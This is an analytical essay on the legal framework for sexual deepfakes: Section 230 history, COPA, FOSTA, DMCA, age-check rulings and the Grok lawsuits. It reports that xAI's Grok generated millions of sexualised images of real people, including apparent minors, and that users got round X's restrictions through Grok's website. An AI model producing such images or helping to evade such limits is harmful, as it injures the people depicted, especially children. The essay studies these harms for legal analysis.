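# Will laws against sexual deepfakes set the general legal framework for AI?

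## How a narrow rule can become a general one

A sexual deepfake is a realistic sexual or nude image or video of an identifiable real person, made or altered with AI. In 2025 and 2026, lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and Britain wrote new rules against such images and the software that makes them, while people shown in the images sued AI companies. Judges and legislators must now decide who is liable for what a model produces, how companies must mark synthetic content, and who may distribute a model. These questions concern every AI system, and the answers could stay confined to sexual imagery or become the general legal framework for AI.

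Internet law has a similar example in Section 230, which keeps US courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content someone else provided. Congress passed it as part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a law aimed largely at indecent material. The provision now protects services in disputes that have nothing to do with indecency.

In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced thousands of sexualised images of adults and children at the request of users of X. Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* treated the episode as part of a wider uncertainty over who is liable for harm from a chatbot's output, alongside lawsuits accusing ChatGPT and Character.AI of pushing people toward suicide. Ari Waldman, a law professor whom Axios interviewed, said that Section 230 would protect X if a third party had created the images,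 but that the protection is not automatic when people create them with the company's own AI tools. That argument does not depend on the images being sexual, so a court that accepted it could also apply it to a chatbot's defamatory statements or dangerous medical advice.

### The basic terms

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means intimate images, real or synthetic, that someone makes or shares without the consent of the person shown. Examples include stolen intimate photographs and sexual deepfakes of unwilling adults. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of minors, regardless of consent, and is illegal to make, hold or share in most countries. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) states that sexualised images of children generated or altered by AI are CSAM.

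National laws are less uniform. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) requires a real, identifiable person, while some definitions of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) also cover a child who does not exist. American law is narrower here because the Supreme Court extended free-speech protection to some wholly synthetic images in 2002.

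A nudification tool is software that turns a photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude or sexual image. Some apps do only this, but general-purpose chatbots and image editors can sometimes do it too, which makes the category hard to define in a statute. Mai and colleagues also distinguish between the trained model itself, a tool that users run on their own machines, and a service that a company runs for them. A company that runs a service can see requests and block them, but the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, cannot see how it is used after the download.

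The press still often uses the older phrase "deepfake pornography". *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) explains that activists object to it because "pornography" implies consent.

### Who stands between a model and a victim

Ding and colleagues, computer scientists at Brown University, used more than a hundred sources to identify 11 kinds of technology behind synthetic nonconsensual intimate imagery. Some create the images, while others distribute them, help people find them, supply the infrastructure or collect the money.

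Making and spreading a sexual deepfake can involve many parties. A developer trains a model. If the model is open-weight, a hosting site may store its files for others to download. An app maker builds an interface around the model, an app store offers the app, and a payment firm processes the fee. The user uploads a photograph and asks for the image, which a platform then distributes. Several of these firms are intermediaries, services that carry, host or help people find what others publish. The law has traditionally treated intermediaries more leniently than authors.

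The old categories fit Grok badly because companies under Musk's control trained the model, ran the chatbot and owned the platform where the chatbot posted its images. Ding and colleagues also describe the roles of other firms. App stores supplied the app, and payment processors became involved when X restricted the chatbot's image feature to paying subscribers on January 9, 2026. Free users could still reach the model through Grok's website and mobile app.

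Most American statutes target only the individual at the end of this chain. Of 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues read in May 2026, only five explicitly addressed technology companies or their products. That count is generous, because it includes a Texas law that mentions developers of publicly accessible AI software in an exception. Arkansas went furthest in holding developers responsible, by letting its attorney general sue the provider or developer of an image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards.

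A law that punishes a man for posting a fake nude of a colleague changes little for AI companies. But a duty on the developer, the hosting site or the payment firm could have wider effects, because those firms also serve every other use of the model, and a safeguard or liability rule designed for one use may be hard to confine to it.

There is pressure to move in that direction. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, audited the exposure of sitting members of national parliaments across the European Union and found that it was no lower in countries with deepfake-specific laws. Shultz blames weak enforcement, and argues that removing images afterwards cannot address a harm that people often produce with software downloaded to their own devices. The comparison cannot settle whether the laws worked, because countries with more abuse may legislate sooner. The argument about timing still holds,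 because a removal duty starts only once an image exists.

### Four routes from one harm to others

**Courts apply reasoning from one dispute to the new facts of later ones.** In the Middle District of Florida's *T.V. v. Grindr, LLC* (2024), a parent sued a dating app after the suicide of a minor who, according to the complaint, had been drawn through the app into sexual relationships with adults. A magistrate judge, who prepares recommendations for a district judge, distinguished users' messages from the company's own design choices, such as not using age detection. In May 2025, another judge of the same court quoted that passage in a suit against Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot app, over the death of a boy who had used it. The judge let the design defect claims proceed. Under such claims, a seller is liable for injuries caused by a fault in a product's design rather than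 in how one unit was built.

The Grindr recommendation carried only modest authority because no district judge had adopted it before the parties ended that case. The chatbot ruling also relied on a decision about a Lyft driver whom the company's app had allegedly distracted, one of several sources of ideas about defective apps at the time.

**Legislators reuse wording.** A Texas statute on pornographic websites requires age checks where more than one-third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. House Bill 18, a Texas statute mainly about social media, contains almost the same threshold. The Supreme Court upheld the website statute in 2025. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that the Supreme Court's decision foreclosed the challenge to House Bill 18's age-check clause. Legislatures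 have a strong reason to reuse tested wording, because it can save them a lawsuit.

**Agencies and technical systems take on new work.** The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove reported nonconsensual intimate images (NCII) within 48 hours and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Platforms therefore need complaint forms, staff and software that compares files, and this software works the same way whatever the files show. Congress put the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, in charge of enforcement. Separately, President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directs the FTC's chairman to issue a policy statement on how the ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models (Federal Register, 2025). Having both tasks makes it easier for the FTC to reuse staff, procedures and enforcement habits, though this does not prove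 that it has done so.

**Political bargains exempt one harm.** The same order calls for a federal law that would preempt, or displace, state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. It also forbids the officials drafting the proposal to include lawful state child-safety laws among those displaced. If Congress accepted such a bargain, child protection would become one of the few grounds on which a state could still regulate AI, and state legislators would have a strong reason to present other AI rules as child-safety rules.

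The exemption applies only to the proposal to Congress. The order places no matching limit on its task force for suing states over their AI laws or on its conditions for federal broadband money. The list of exemptions does not include adult victims of NCII.

### What counts as carrying over

A rule made for sexual imagery has carried over only if it covers AI systems or harms outside sexual imagery, or if another law that covers them cites or copies it. The test is strict because almost any two technology laws have something in common, and a looser test would count that similarity as influence.

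Texas's House Bill 18 put sexual and non-sexual harms under a single duty. One clause required social media companies to keep known minors away from material that promotes sexual exploitation, suicide, eating disorders, drug abuse or bullying. The Fifth Circuit held in July 2026 that Section 230 preempts this clause, so the duty is unenforceable and the bill has not extended a rule about sexual material to other harms. The age-check clause fared better in court, but it covers only sexual material. The case concerned content that users post, and it leaves open how Section 230 applies to content that a model generates.

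The chatbot ruling in Florida comes closer to passing the test, because it binds an AI company and the harm was a suicide. But the Grindr case was about meetings between a minor and adults, not mainly about a rule on sexual imagery, and the chatbot ruling was an early one that only let the claims proceed. The ruling is better evidence that a narrow rule can become a general one than that deepfake law has done so.

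Laws often resemble each other without one having been copied from another. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM. Tennessee criminalises tools designed for that purpose, and England and Wales now criminalise image generators made with the intention of creating it. Mai and colleagues describe the two American laws as mirroring the English approach. But both American statutes date from 2025 and the English offence comes from an Act of 2026, so the similarity cannot by itself show that the states copied the finished English law. Drafters in all three places had to cover purpose-built generators without banning every image editor, and may have reached similar answers independently. All three provisions also apply only to sexual imagery, so even proven copying would not show a narrow rule becoming a general one.

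Some unsettled definitions could later have wide effects. British and American guidance treats data that can be converted into an illegal image as equivalent to the image, so offenders cannot escape the law by storing images in a zip file. Mai and colleagues ask whether a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are data of this kind. If they are, offences written for pictures could apply to the model itself, and a site that hosts the model might be treated like one that hosts the pictures. The analogy is weak because a set of weights, unlike a zip file, does not correspond to a particular image. A ruling that accepted the analogy would still concern CSAM. It would become a general rule once a court or legislature relied on it to restrict models for some other reason.

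### Two meanings of safety, and the phrase "edge case"

People often mean different things by AI safety. UNICEF, which asks developers for "safety-by-design" and robust guardrails, means protection from abuse that is happening now. Others mean preventing severe harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as help with building weapons or a system that its operators can no longer control. A rule can serve one kind of safety without serving the other. For example, a filter that refuses to undress people in photographs doesn't stop a model from helping with a cyberattack. Legally permitting outsiders to test a model before its release could help with both, depending on what the testers are allowed to look for.

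Sexual deepfakes seem too common to be called an edge case. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, led by RMIT University in Melbourne. Seven percent had experienced such abuse since turning 18, which includes threats to release images as well as making and sharing them. Almost 87 percent of the victims said it had affected their health, relationships, work or finances. UNICEF estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. It modelled this figure from household surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country.

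Whether men or women appear to be victims more often depends on the method of counting. In the RMIT survey, 10.2 percent of men and 3.8 percent of women reported the abuse, though women reported more fear and worse effects. In Shultz's audit of 5,872 parliamentarians, one in fourteen women and one in five hundred men were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. The survey relied on people's accounts of their own experience, including threats, while the audit relied on evidence of exposure online. Blackmail of men with fake images that never reach the public web may explain part of the difference.

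Prevalence figures do not fully answer the objection that sexual deepfakes are an edge case, because something common can still be untypical. A sexual deepfake has an identifiable victim, the injury is easy to recognise, and few people will defend the image in public. Much of what legislators fear from AI has none of these features. A chatbot may give bad advice along with a great deal of good advice, and a frontier model may have a dangerous capability that has not yet injured anyone. A liability rule that works well for sexual deepfakes could work poorly in these cases, even if courts have good legal grounds for extending it.

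## How pornography and child protection shaped internet law

The claim that American internet law grew out of fights over pornography is partly true. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 led to both Section 230 and a Supreme Court ruling that speech on the internet deserves full constitutional protection. Both apply far beyond sexual material, and both limit what governments and plaintiffs can demand of online services. Courts struck down the main duties to keep sexual material from children, and the duties that survived have not spread far beyond sexual content. Copyright, privacy and competition law mostly grew out of other disputes. This history is an awkward precedent for sexual deepfakes because most of the new rules against them impose duties.

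### Two libel suits over moderation

A case about an obscene book shaped the rules for intermediaries long before the web existed. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller under an ordinance that punished sellers even if they did not know what a book contained. The court reasoned that sellers would then stock only books they had inspected, and the public would lose lawful books along with obscene ones. *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet* (2019), a history of Section 230 by law professor Jeff Kosseff, begins with this bookseller.

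In 1991 a federal court in New York applied the same idea to libel on a computer network. In *Cubby v. CompuServe*, the company behind an electronic newsletter sued CompuServe, an early online service, over statements in another newsletter called Rumorville. An outside company managed the forum that carried Rumorville, and CompuServe had no chance to read an issue before it went online. The judge compared the service to a library, a book store or a newsstand, in a passage that the Digital Media Law Project quotes. CompuServe could be liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the statements, according to the extract that Phrack, a hackers' magazine, reprinted. A commentary of the time in the DiscMaster archive argued that if *Smith* protected an online service against a libel claim, it should also protect one against an obscenity charge.

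Prodigy, a competitor of CompuServe, fared worse. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a securities firm sued over anonymous messages on Prodigy's "Money Talk" bulletin board that accused the firm and its president of criminal fraud. Prodigy had advertised itself as a family-oriented service and compared itself to a newspaper. It issued guidelines, used software to screen every posting for offensive language, and gave its "Board Leaders" a tool for deleting messages. Justice Stuart Ain of the Supreme Court of New York, a trial court, ruled that these choices made Prodigy a publisher. MediaLawLetter (1995), a newsletter for media lawyers, explained that the law would therefore treat Prodigy as if it had written the messages itself.

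Prodigy objected that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand. Ain answered that the company had chosen editorial control for its commercial benefits and had to accept the greater liability that came with it.

Together, the two rulings favored services that did not review what they carried. CompuServe escaped liability because it exercised little control, while Prodigy risked liability by trying to keep its boards clean. Ain doubted that other services would give up moderation in response, because customers who wanted a family service might pay enough to cover the extra risk. His ruling bound no other court, and it left open whether the messages were false. Neither suit involved sexual material, but a service would need Prodigy's methods to keep pornography away from children, a subject Congress was debating at the time.

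### Section 230 as an alternative to censorship

In 1995 the Senate adopted an amendment by Senator James Exon that made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. In the House of Representatives, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden preferred to leave filtering to parents and online services. According to a footnote in the Supreme Court's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), House members offered their text as a substitute for Exon's, but Congress enacted both without holding hearings on either. Senator Patrick Leahy complained that the Senate had gone in "willy-nilly". The two provisions became part of a large telecommunications law that dealt mainly with competition in telephone service, video and broadcasting.

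Section 230, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, contains two main protections. The first, the 26-word sentence that Kosseff's title refers to, bars treating a service as the publisher of what another "information content provider" supplied. The second protects a service that removes material in good faith because it considers the material obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Together, these protections let a service moderate without taking on a publisher's liability or fearing damages claims from the people whose posts it removed.

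An information content provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. Someone who writes a libellous post fits this definition and remains liable for the post. A central question in the Grok lawsuits is whether an AI company also fits the definition when its model generates an image.

Congress exempted some areas from Section 230 from the start, including federal criminal law, intellectual property law and communications privacy law. A service that broke the federal statutes on obscenity or CSAM therefore could not use Section 230 as a defence.

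The 26 words of Section 230 do not mention sex. Congress was worried about both libel and indecency, and it addressed both with wording that covers "any information". Judges later applied that wording to other disputes without having to extend a rule about pornography. Section 230 is therefore good evidence that a fight over sexual material can produce a general rule, but much weaker evidence that a rule written only for sexual material will later become general.

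### The indecency rules fall

Twenty plaintiffs, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), sued as soon as President Clinton signed the act. They challenged its bans on sending "indecent" messages to minors and on displaying "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. Each offence carried up to two years in prison.

In *Reno*, the Supreme Court held that both bans violated the First Amendment. Congress had defined neither term, and the bans could cover discussions of safe sex or prison rape. A parent who emailed information on birth control to a 17-year-old at college could go to prison if people in the college town found it offensive. Most online forums were open to everyone, so a speaker would have to assume that a minor was present and say only what suited children.

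The act offered a defence to anyone who checked ages with a credit card or an adult identification number. Commercial pornographers already did this, but most non-commercial sites could not afford it. The trial court had also found that reasonably effective filtering software for parents would soon be widely available, and the government had not explained why this less restrictive method would fail.

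Part of the ruling applied to internet speech in general. The government wanted the more lenient standard that courts apply to radio and television. The justices refused because that standard depends on a long history of regulation, a scarcity of frequencies and the way broadcasts intrude into the home, and they found none of these online. Any later law that restricted internet speech for its content, on any subject, had to meet the stricter test. The failed indecency law had led to a general rule, though one that restrains legislators.

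The court removed the words "or indecent" from the first ban and left the prohibition on obscene messages in force. Section 230 also stayed in force because nobody had challenged it. Section 230's sponsors had first asked Congress to pass it without Exon's prohibitions on indecency, and the litigation gave them roughly that.

### *Zeran* and knowing about a libel

The leading interpretation of Section 230 arose from a hoax. In April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The advertisement listed "Ken" as the contact, with the home phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. Zeran complained to AOL, which promised to remove the message, but new ones appeared over the following days. By the end of the month he was receiving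 an abusive call about every two minutes, and he received many death threats after an Oklahoma radio announcer read the first posting on air.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Zeran argued before the Fourth Circuit that AOL had to act once he had told it about the hoax. Bookshops and newsstands had always been liable for libels they knew about, a rule called distributor liability, and Section 230 mentioned only publishers. The court replied that libel law treats a distributor as a kind of publisher, so Section 230 covered both.

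The judges also thought liability after notice would work badly online. A service would have to investigate every complaint and make a quick legal judgment on it. Since it could be liable for leaving a message up but not for taking it down, it would tend to remove whatever anyone complained about. Moderation would become risky again, because a service that looked for offensive posts would know about more of them.

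Under this reading, a service can know about a libel, leave it online and owe the victim nothing. One critic, in FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, objected that the court had gone beyond the statute and its history by finding a broad aim of promoting free speech in a provision that Congress wrote to encourage the screening of adult content. The section's heading and several of its stated policies support this criticism. But Congress also declared a policy of keeping the internet market free of federal and state regulation, so the court did not invent the wider purpose. Carome, Jain and Coleman (2010), in *Fourth Circuit Augments Protections*, reported that courts across the country had consistently followed *Zeran*, though they were not neutral, since their firm had represented AOL.

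### Synthetic images of children

Congress passed another law in 1996 that anticipated the problem of AI-generated images. The Child Pornography Prevention Act kept the existing ban on sexual images of real minors and extended it to three more categories. The first was any sexual image that "appears to be" of a minor, including computer-generated pictures. The second was innocent pictures of real children altered to look sexual, a technique then known as morphing. The third was material promoted as showing minors, whatever it actually showed.

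In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002, text at FindLaw), the Supreme Court struck down the first and last of these additions. An earlier decision, *New York v. Ferber* (1982), had allowed states to ban CSAM because of how it is made. Each image records a child's abuse, its circulation injures the child again, and the trade gives abusers a reason to produce more. But a wholly synthetic image records no crime, and making it victimizes no one. The ban also had no exception for works of value, and the justices worried that it could cover films of *Romeo and Juliet*, in which Juliet is 13.

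The government answered that offenders could use synthetic images to entice children, or that the images could encourage them to commit abuse. The court considered these links too indirect, because speech that merely tends to encourage crime is still protected. It was also unconvinced that synthetic images would sustain the market for real ones. It reasoned that if buyers could not tell the two apart, producers would have little reason to risk abusing real children.

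Nobody in the case had challenged the morphing provision, as the ACLU's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech* pointed out, so the court did not rule on it. It did remark that morphing, unlike wholly synthetic imagery, affects actual children, which brings it nearer to the material that *Ferber* allowed states to ban. Federal appeals courts have since generally upheld convictions for morphed images. A sexual deepfake of a real child belongs in the same category as these images.

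The ruling gives less support to bans on sexual deepfakes of adults. The justices listed defamation, incitement, obscenity and pornography made with real children as kinds of speech that the First Amendment does not protect. The list does not include adult deepfakes as such, so a legislature that bans them must show that they are obscene or defamatory, or find another justification, such as privacy. A state that bans the tool instead of the image faces a similar difficulty.

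Congress tried again in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which covers computer-generated images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor and, separately, obscene depictions of minors. Neither the failed ban nor its replacement has become a general rule about synthetic media. *Ferber* and the 2002 decision both depended on whether making the image had victimized a child, and that question has little application outside sexual abuse.

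### The failure of the Child Online Protection Act

After *Reno*, Congress wrote a narrower law to keep pornography from children. The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 (COPA) applied only to commercial communications on the web, and only to material "harmful to minors", which it defined. It exempted internet access providers, search tools and companies that merely hosted other people's material. Defendants faced up to six months in prison and a fine of $50,000, but they had a defence if they had restricted minors' access in good faith, for example with a credit card check.

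Despite these changes, the Supreme Court kept an injunction against COPA in place in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), because filtering software on home computers was probably less restrictive and more effective than the law. A trial court made the injunction permanent in 2007, an appeals court upheld it in 2008, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2009, so the government never enforced the law.

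One small part of the effort did take effect. The same legislation amended Section 230 to require services to tell new customers that parental control products exist, and that duty remains in the U.S. Code.

### FOSTA and the limits of an exception

In 2018 Congress created a new exception to Section 230, which again concerned sex. Its main target was Backpage, a classified advertising site that dominated the online market for commercial sex. Prosecutors said they could convict traffickers but not the websites that profited from the traffickers' advertisements. The New Republic recalled that Manhattan district attorney Cyrus Vance promised the law would "finally enable action" against such sites.

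The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) made it a federal crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with up to 25 years in prison for aggravated cases. It also withdrew Section 230 as a defence to certain civil claims over sex trafficking, and to state prosecutions for conduct that would be a crime under the federal trafficking laws or the new provision.

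Prosecutors rarely used the new crime that FOSTA created. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found at least 11 federal criminal cases from 2014 to 2020 against people who controlled platforms in the online commercial sex market. Only one used the new crime. Prosecutors mostly relied on older racketeering and money laundering statutes, which they said worked well. The authorities had seized Backpage five days before FOSTA became law. By March 2021, no victim had received restitution or damages under the new provision, and a court had dismissed the only civil suit that invoked it.

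Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate by new GAO report* (2021) described the reaction of critics who had predicted that the law would miss its target. But the count leaves out state prosecutions and trafficking suits that benefited from FOSTA's new exception to Section 230, as well as what services did out of caution. Craigslist, for example, closed its personal ads before the president signed the bill. Gretta Goodwin, the GAO official responsible for the report, told Filter that after three years it might be too soon to call the law of little use.

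The GAO could not separate the wider effects of FOSTA from those of the Backpage seizure, because the two came so close together. After April 2018, many operators moved their platforms overseas, and the market broke up among many sites. Investigators then had more trouble gathering evidence, partly because Backpage had usually answered legal requests for information and foreign sites might not.

Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* cites studies suggesting that FOSTA probably put sex workers at greater risk. Many had used websites to advertise and communicate, and some had to work on the street once the sites were gone. The article treats the law as a warning to anyone who wants to amend Section 230 again. That seems fair even if the seizure caused part of the harm, because the response of services such as Craigslist shows that a liability rule aimed at criminals can also lead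 companies to remove lawful speech.

After FOSTA, Congress had added no further category of claim to Section 230's list of exceptions by 2024, despite years of complaints about terrorism, drug sales and election lies. This suggests that exceptions for sexual harm do not naturally lead to exceptions for other harms.

### Age checks return

The Supreme Court changed course on age checks in 2025, in a case about House Bill 1181, the Texas statute on pornographic websites. According to *Screening Speech* (Easley, 2026), sites that do not check ages face fines of up to $10,000 a day per violation.

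The dispute was largely about how closely judges should examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, a government must show that it has a compelling interest and chose the least restrictive way to serve it, and few laws pass. Under rational-basis review, a law needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim. Under intermediate scrutiny, which lies between the two, a law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

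Each court in the case applied a different standard of review. The trial judge blocked the law because he thought Texas had more effective and less restrictive options, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court ruling shifts ground on online age verification and free speech*. The Fifth Circuit applied rational-basis review to the age checks and allowed them. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), six Supreme Court justices applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the requirement.

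The majority's reasoning depends on a distinction peculiar to sexual material, some of which is obscene for children but not for adults. States may therefore keep that material from children but not from adults. The majority held that the power to exclude children includes the ordinary means of doing so, including asking for proof of age, as with alcohol and firearms. Adults have a right to see the material, but not without showing their age, so the burden on them is incidental and strict scrutiny does not apply.

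Justice Elena Kagan disagreed, writing for the three dissenters. The law makes it harder for adults to see speech that the Constitution protects for them, and it does so because of the speech's content. In her view, this required strict scrutiny, as Howe (2025) reported in *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*.

The majority distinguished *Reno* and the COPA case by describing the earlier laws as bans that applied to adults and minors alike. That description fits the law in *Reno* better, because the trial court there had found that most speakers had no affordable way to check ages. COPA is harder to distinguish because a commercial site could comply with it by checking ages, as a site must do under the Texas law. The main difference is that COPA made age checks a defence to a crime, while the Texas law requires them directly.

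Techdirt, a technology blog, predicted that states would now try to require age checks on social media and news sites for material they consider harmful, though it acknowledged that the majority had tried to limit its reasoning to sexual content. The prediction is half right so far, because the decision has reached social media through House Bill 18 but has not been extended to a new kind of harm. A state that demanded age checks for violent or political material would find little support in *Paxton*, since the law has no category of such material that adults may see but children may not.

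### Law that came from elsewhere

Large parts of internet law owe little or nothing to pornography. Competition cases against technology companies rest on the Sherman Act of 1890, and in its major internet case of the 1990s, the government accused Microsoft of crushing a rival web browser. Communications privacy law came from wiretapping law, which Congress extended to electronic messages in 1986.

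Child protection also influenced privacy law, through a statute that did not concern sexual content. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which Congress passed in 1998 in the same package as COPA, requires many websites to obtain a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The privacy act is still in force, probably because it regulates what companies do with data, whereas COPA punished them for what they published.

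Copyright is the most important counterexample, because it produced a general method for removing material from the internet. Section 230 does not limit intellectual property law, so online services still faced claims over what their users copied. In *Playboy Enterprises v. Frena* (1993), a federal court in Florida held the operator of a bulletin board liable for photographs that subscribers had uploaded, although he said he had not known about them. The photographs were Playboy's, but the legal issue would have been the same for copyrighted photographs with no sexual content.

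Congress responded in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) with a safe harbour, which protects a service from damages if it meets certain conditions. A hosting service must register an agent to receive complaints, have a policy for terminating repeat infringers and act quickly if it learns of infringing material. It must not profit directly from infringement that it can control. It does not have to search for infringing material.

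To start the procedure, the copyright owner sends the service a written notice that identifies the work and the copy and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The service must then promptly remove the copy and tell the user who posted it. If the user objects in a formal counter-notice, the service forwards it to the owner and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner goes to court first. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice can be liable for the damage it causes.

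This is close to the system Zeran wanted for libel, which the Fourth Circuit had rejected less than a year earlier. The judges feared that services would remove lawful speech on demand, and the DMCA gives services a reason to do so. Congress accepted that risk for copyright and tried to limit it with counter-notices and penalties for false claims. When Congress later wrote the Take It Down Act, which also requires removal after a complaint, the obvious American model was copyright law rather than the 1996 indecency law.

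## The Grok lawsuits and an AI company's liability for what its model makes

Section 230 protects an online service from claims over content that someone else provided. Users asked Grok for the sexualised images of December 2025 and January 2026, but xAI's model made them and the chatbot's own account posted them on X. Several groups of victims, the city of Baltimore and the states of Oregon and Virginia have since sued. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether xAI is liable for any of the images. In the two closest cases, one over AI-written advertisements for penny stocks and the other over a chatbot used by a boy who later killed himself, courts ruled against the AI company at an early stage.

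### What Grok did

X added Grok in December 2024. At first only paying subscribers could tag the chatbot in a post and have it edit a picture, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. The feature opened to everyone on December 24, 2025, according to the law firm Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed for a woman in South Carolina. Anyone could then reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok and ask for a change. Grok posted the altered picture publicly, whether or not the person in it agreed.

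xAI had already used sexual content to sell the product. Its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, came out in August 2025 with a "spicy" mode. The complaint alleges that this mode often produced nudity that the user had not requested. If that is true, xAI will find it harder to put all the blame on its users.

The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised. Scaled up to the full set, that gives about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York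 Times (2026) made a more conservative count of 1.8 million sexualised images of women, at least 41 percent of the posts it reviewed.

With a sample this large, chance could shift the 65 percent by less than one point. The definition of "sexualised" matters far more. The researchers did not look at the prompts or the original photographs and did not determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so the 3 million cannot all be counted as sexual deepfakes of unwilling people. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample, and chance could move it by a fifth in either direction.

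X's safety team first responded on January 3, after nearly a week of complaints. It threatened to suspend users who prompted Grok for illegal content but announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). The restriction to paying subscribers came about five days later. On January 14, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that it would block such images where they are illegal.

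Reuters found in early February that Grok still produced sexualised images of people despite these measures, even when the user warned that the subject had not consented (Claims Journal, *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit*, 2026). AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, found that users were getting around the limits by using Grok's website instead of X (Fortune, 2026).

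### Grok after the restrictions

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, measured what Grok was still doing on X in the weeks that followed. The team used ten accounts to visit the page of Grok's public replies at random times between February 19 and March 27. They collected about 2 million conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image generated by Grok. They could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of these.

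An open-source AI model then flagged 2,643 conversations as ones in which a user explicitly requested intimate imagery of a real person and Grok complied. One researcher reviewed all of them by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the conversations with images. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture and may have consented. Excluding these lowers the share to 2.94 percent.

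The team also tested the AI model on 200 conversations that three of the researchers had labelled independently. The model missed very few real cases but raised many false alarms, so the manual review was necessary. The three researchers sometimes disagreed over whether a photograph showed a real person and whether the result was intimate. A court or regulator applying a statutory definition would face the same difficulty.

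Comparing 3 percent with the earlier 65 percent does not show whether the January restrictions worked, because the campaign group counted every sexualised image, while the Delft researchers counted only explicit requests about real people that Grok fulfilled. The researchers also missed images that users or X had already deleted, and everything that people made on Grok's app or website. The study does show that the abuse continued, since confirmed cases appeared throughout the five weeks.

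The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases. This gives some support to xAI's position that the problem lies with abusive customers, and suggests that suspending repeat offenders would help. But four-fifths of the users appeared only once, and no suspension policy can stop a first request. The study does not report how often Grok refused, the figure a court would most want when judging its safeguards.

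### The three elements of Section 230

Most of the private suits are in federal court in California, where the Ninth Circuit's decisions bind trial judges. Under those decisions, Section 230's main protection applies only if three conditions are met. The defendant must provide an interactive computer service, a broad term that covers most websites and apps. The claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information. And that information must come from "another information content provider".

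The third element causes the most trouble for generative AI. Anyone partly responsible for an item counts as a content provider, so a user and a company can both be providers of the same item. Courts needed a narrower reading of this definition because, read literally, it could remove protection from almost any service. Even a site that corrects a spelling mistake has developed the text in part.

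The Ninth Circuit supplied one in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people looking for one. To register, users had to choose from answers the site had written to questions about their sex, their sexual orientation, whether they would bring children and what they wanted in a housemate. Housing groups sued, alleging that this violated housing discrimination laws.

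The court held that a service helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially" to what allegedly makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had written the questions, required the answers and used them to filter searches, so it had no immunity for that part of the site. It kept its immunity for a box in which users could write whatever they liked, because it had done nothing to encourage the discriminatory remarks that some of them wrote there.

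An example in the opinion fits image editing well. An editor who trims a user's post or fixes its spelling keeps immunity, but loses it by deleting the word "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal an artwork, because that edit makes an innocent sentence libellous.

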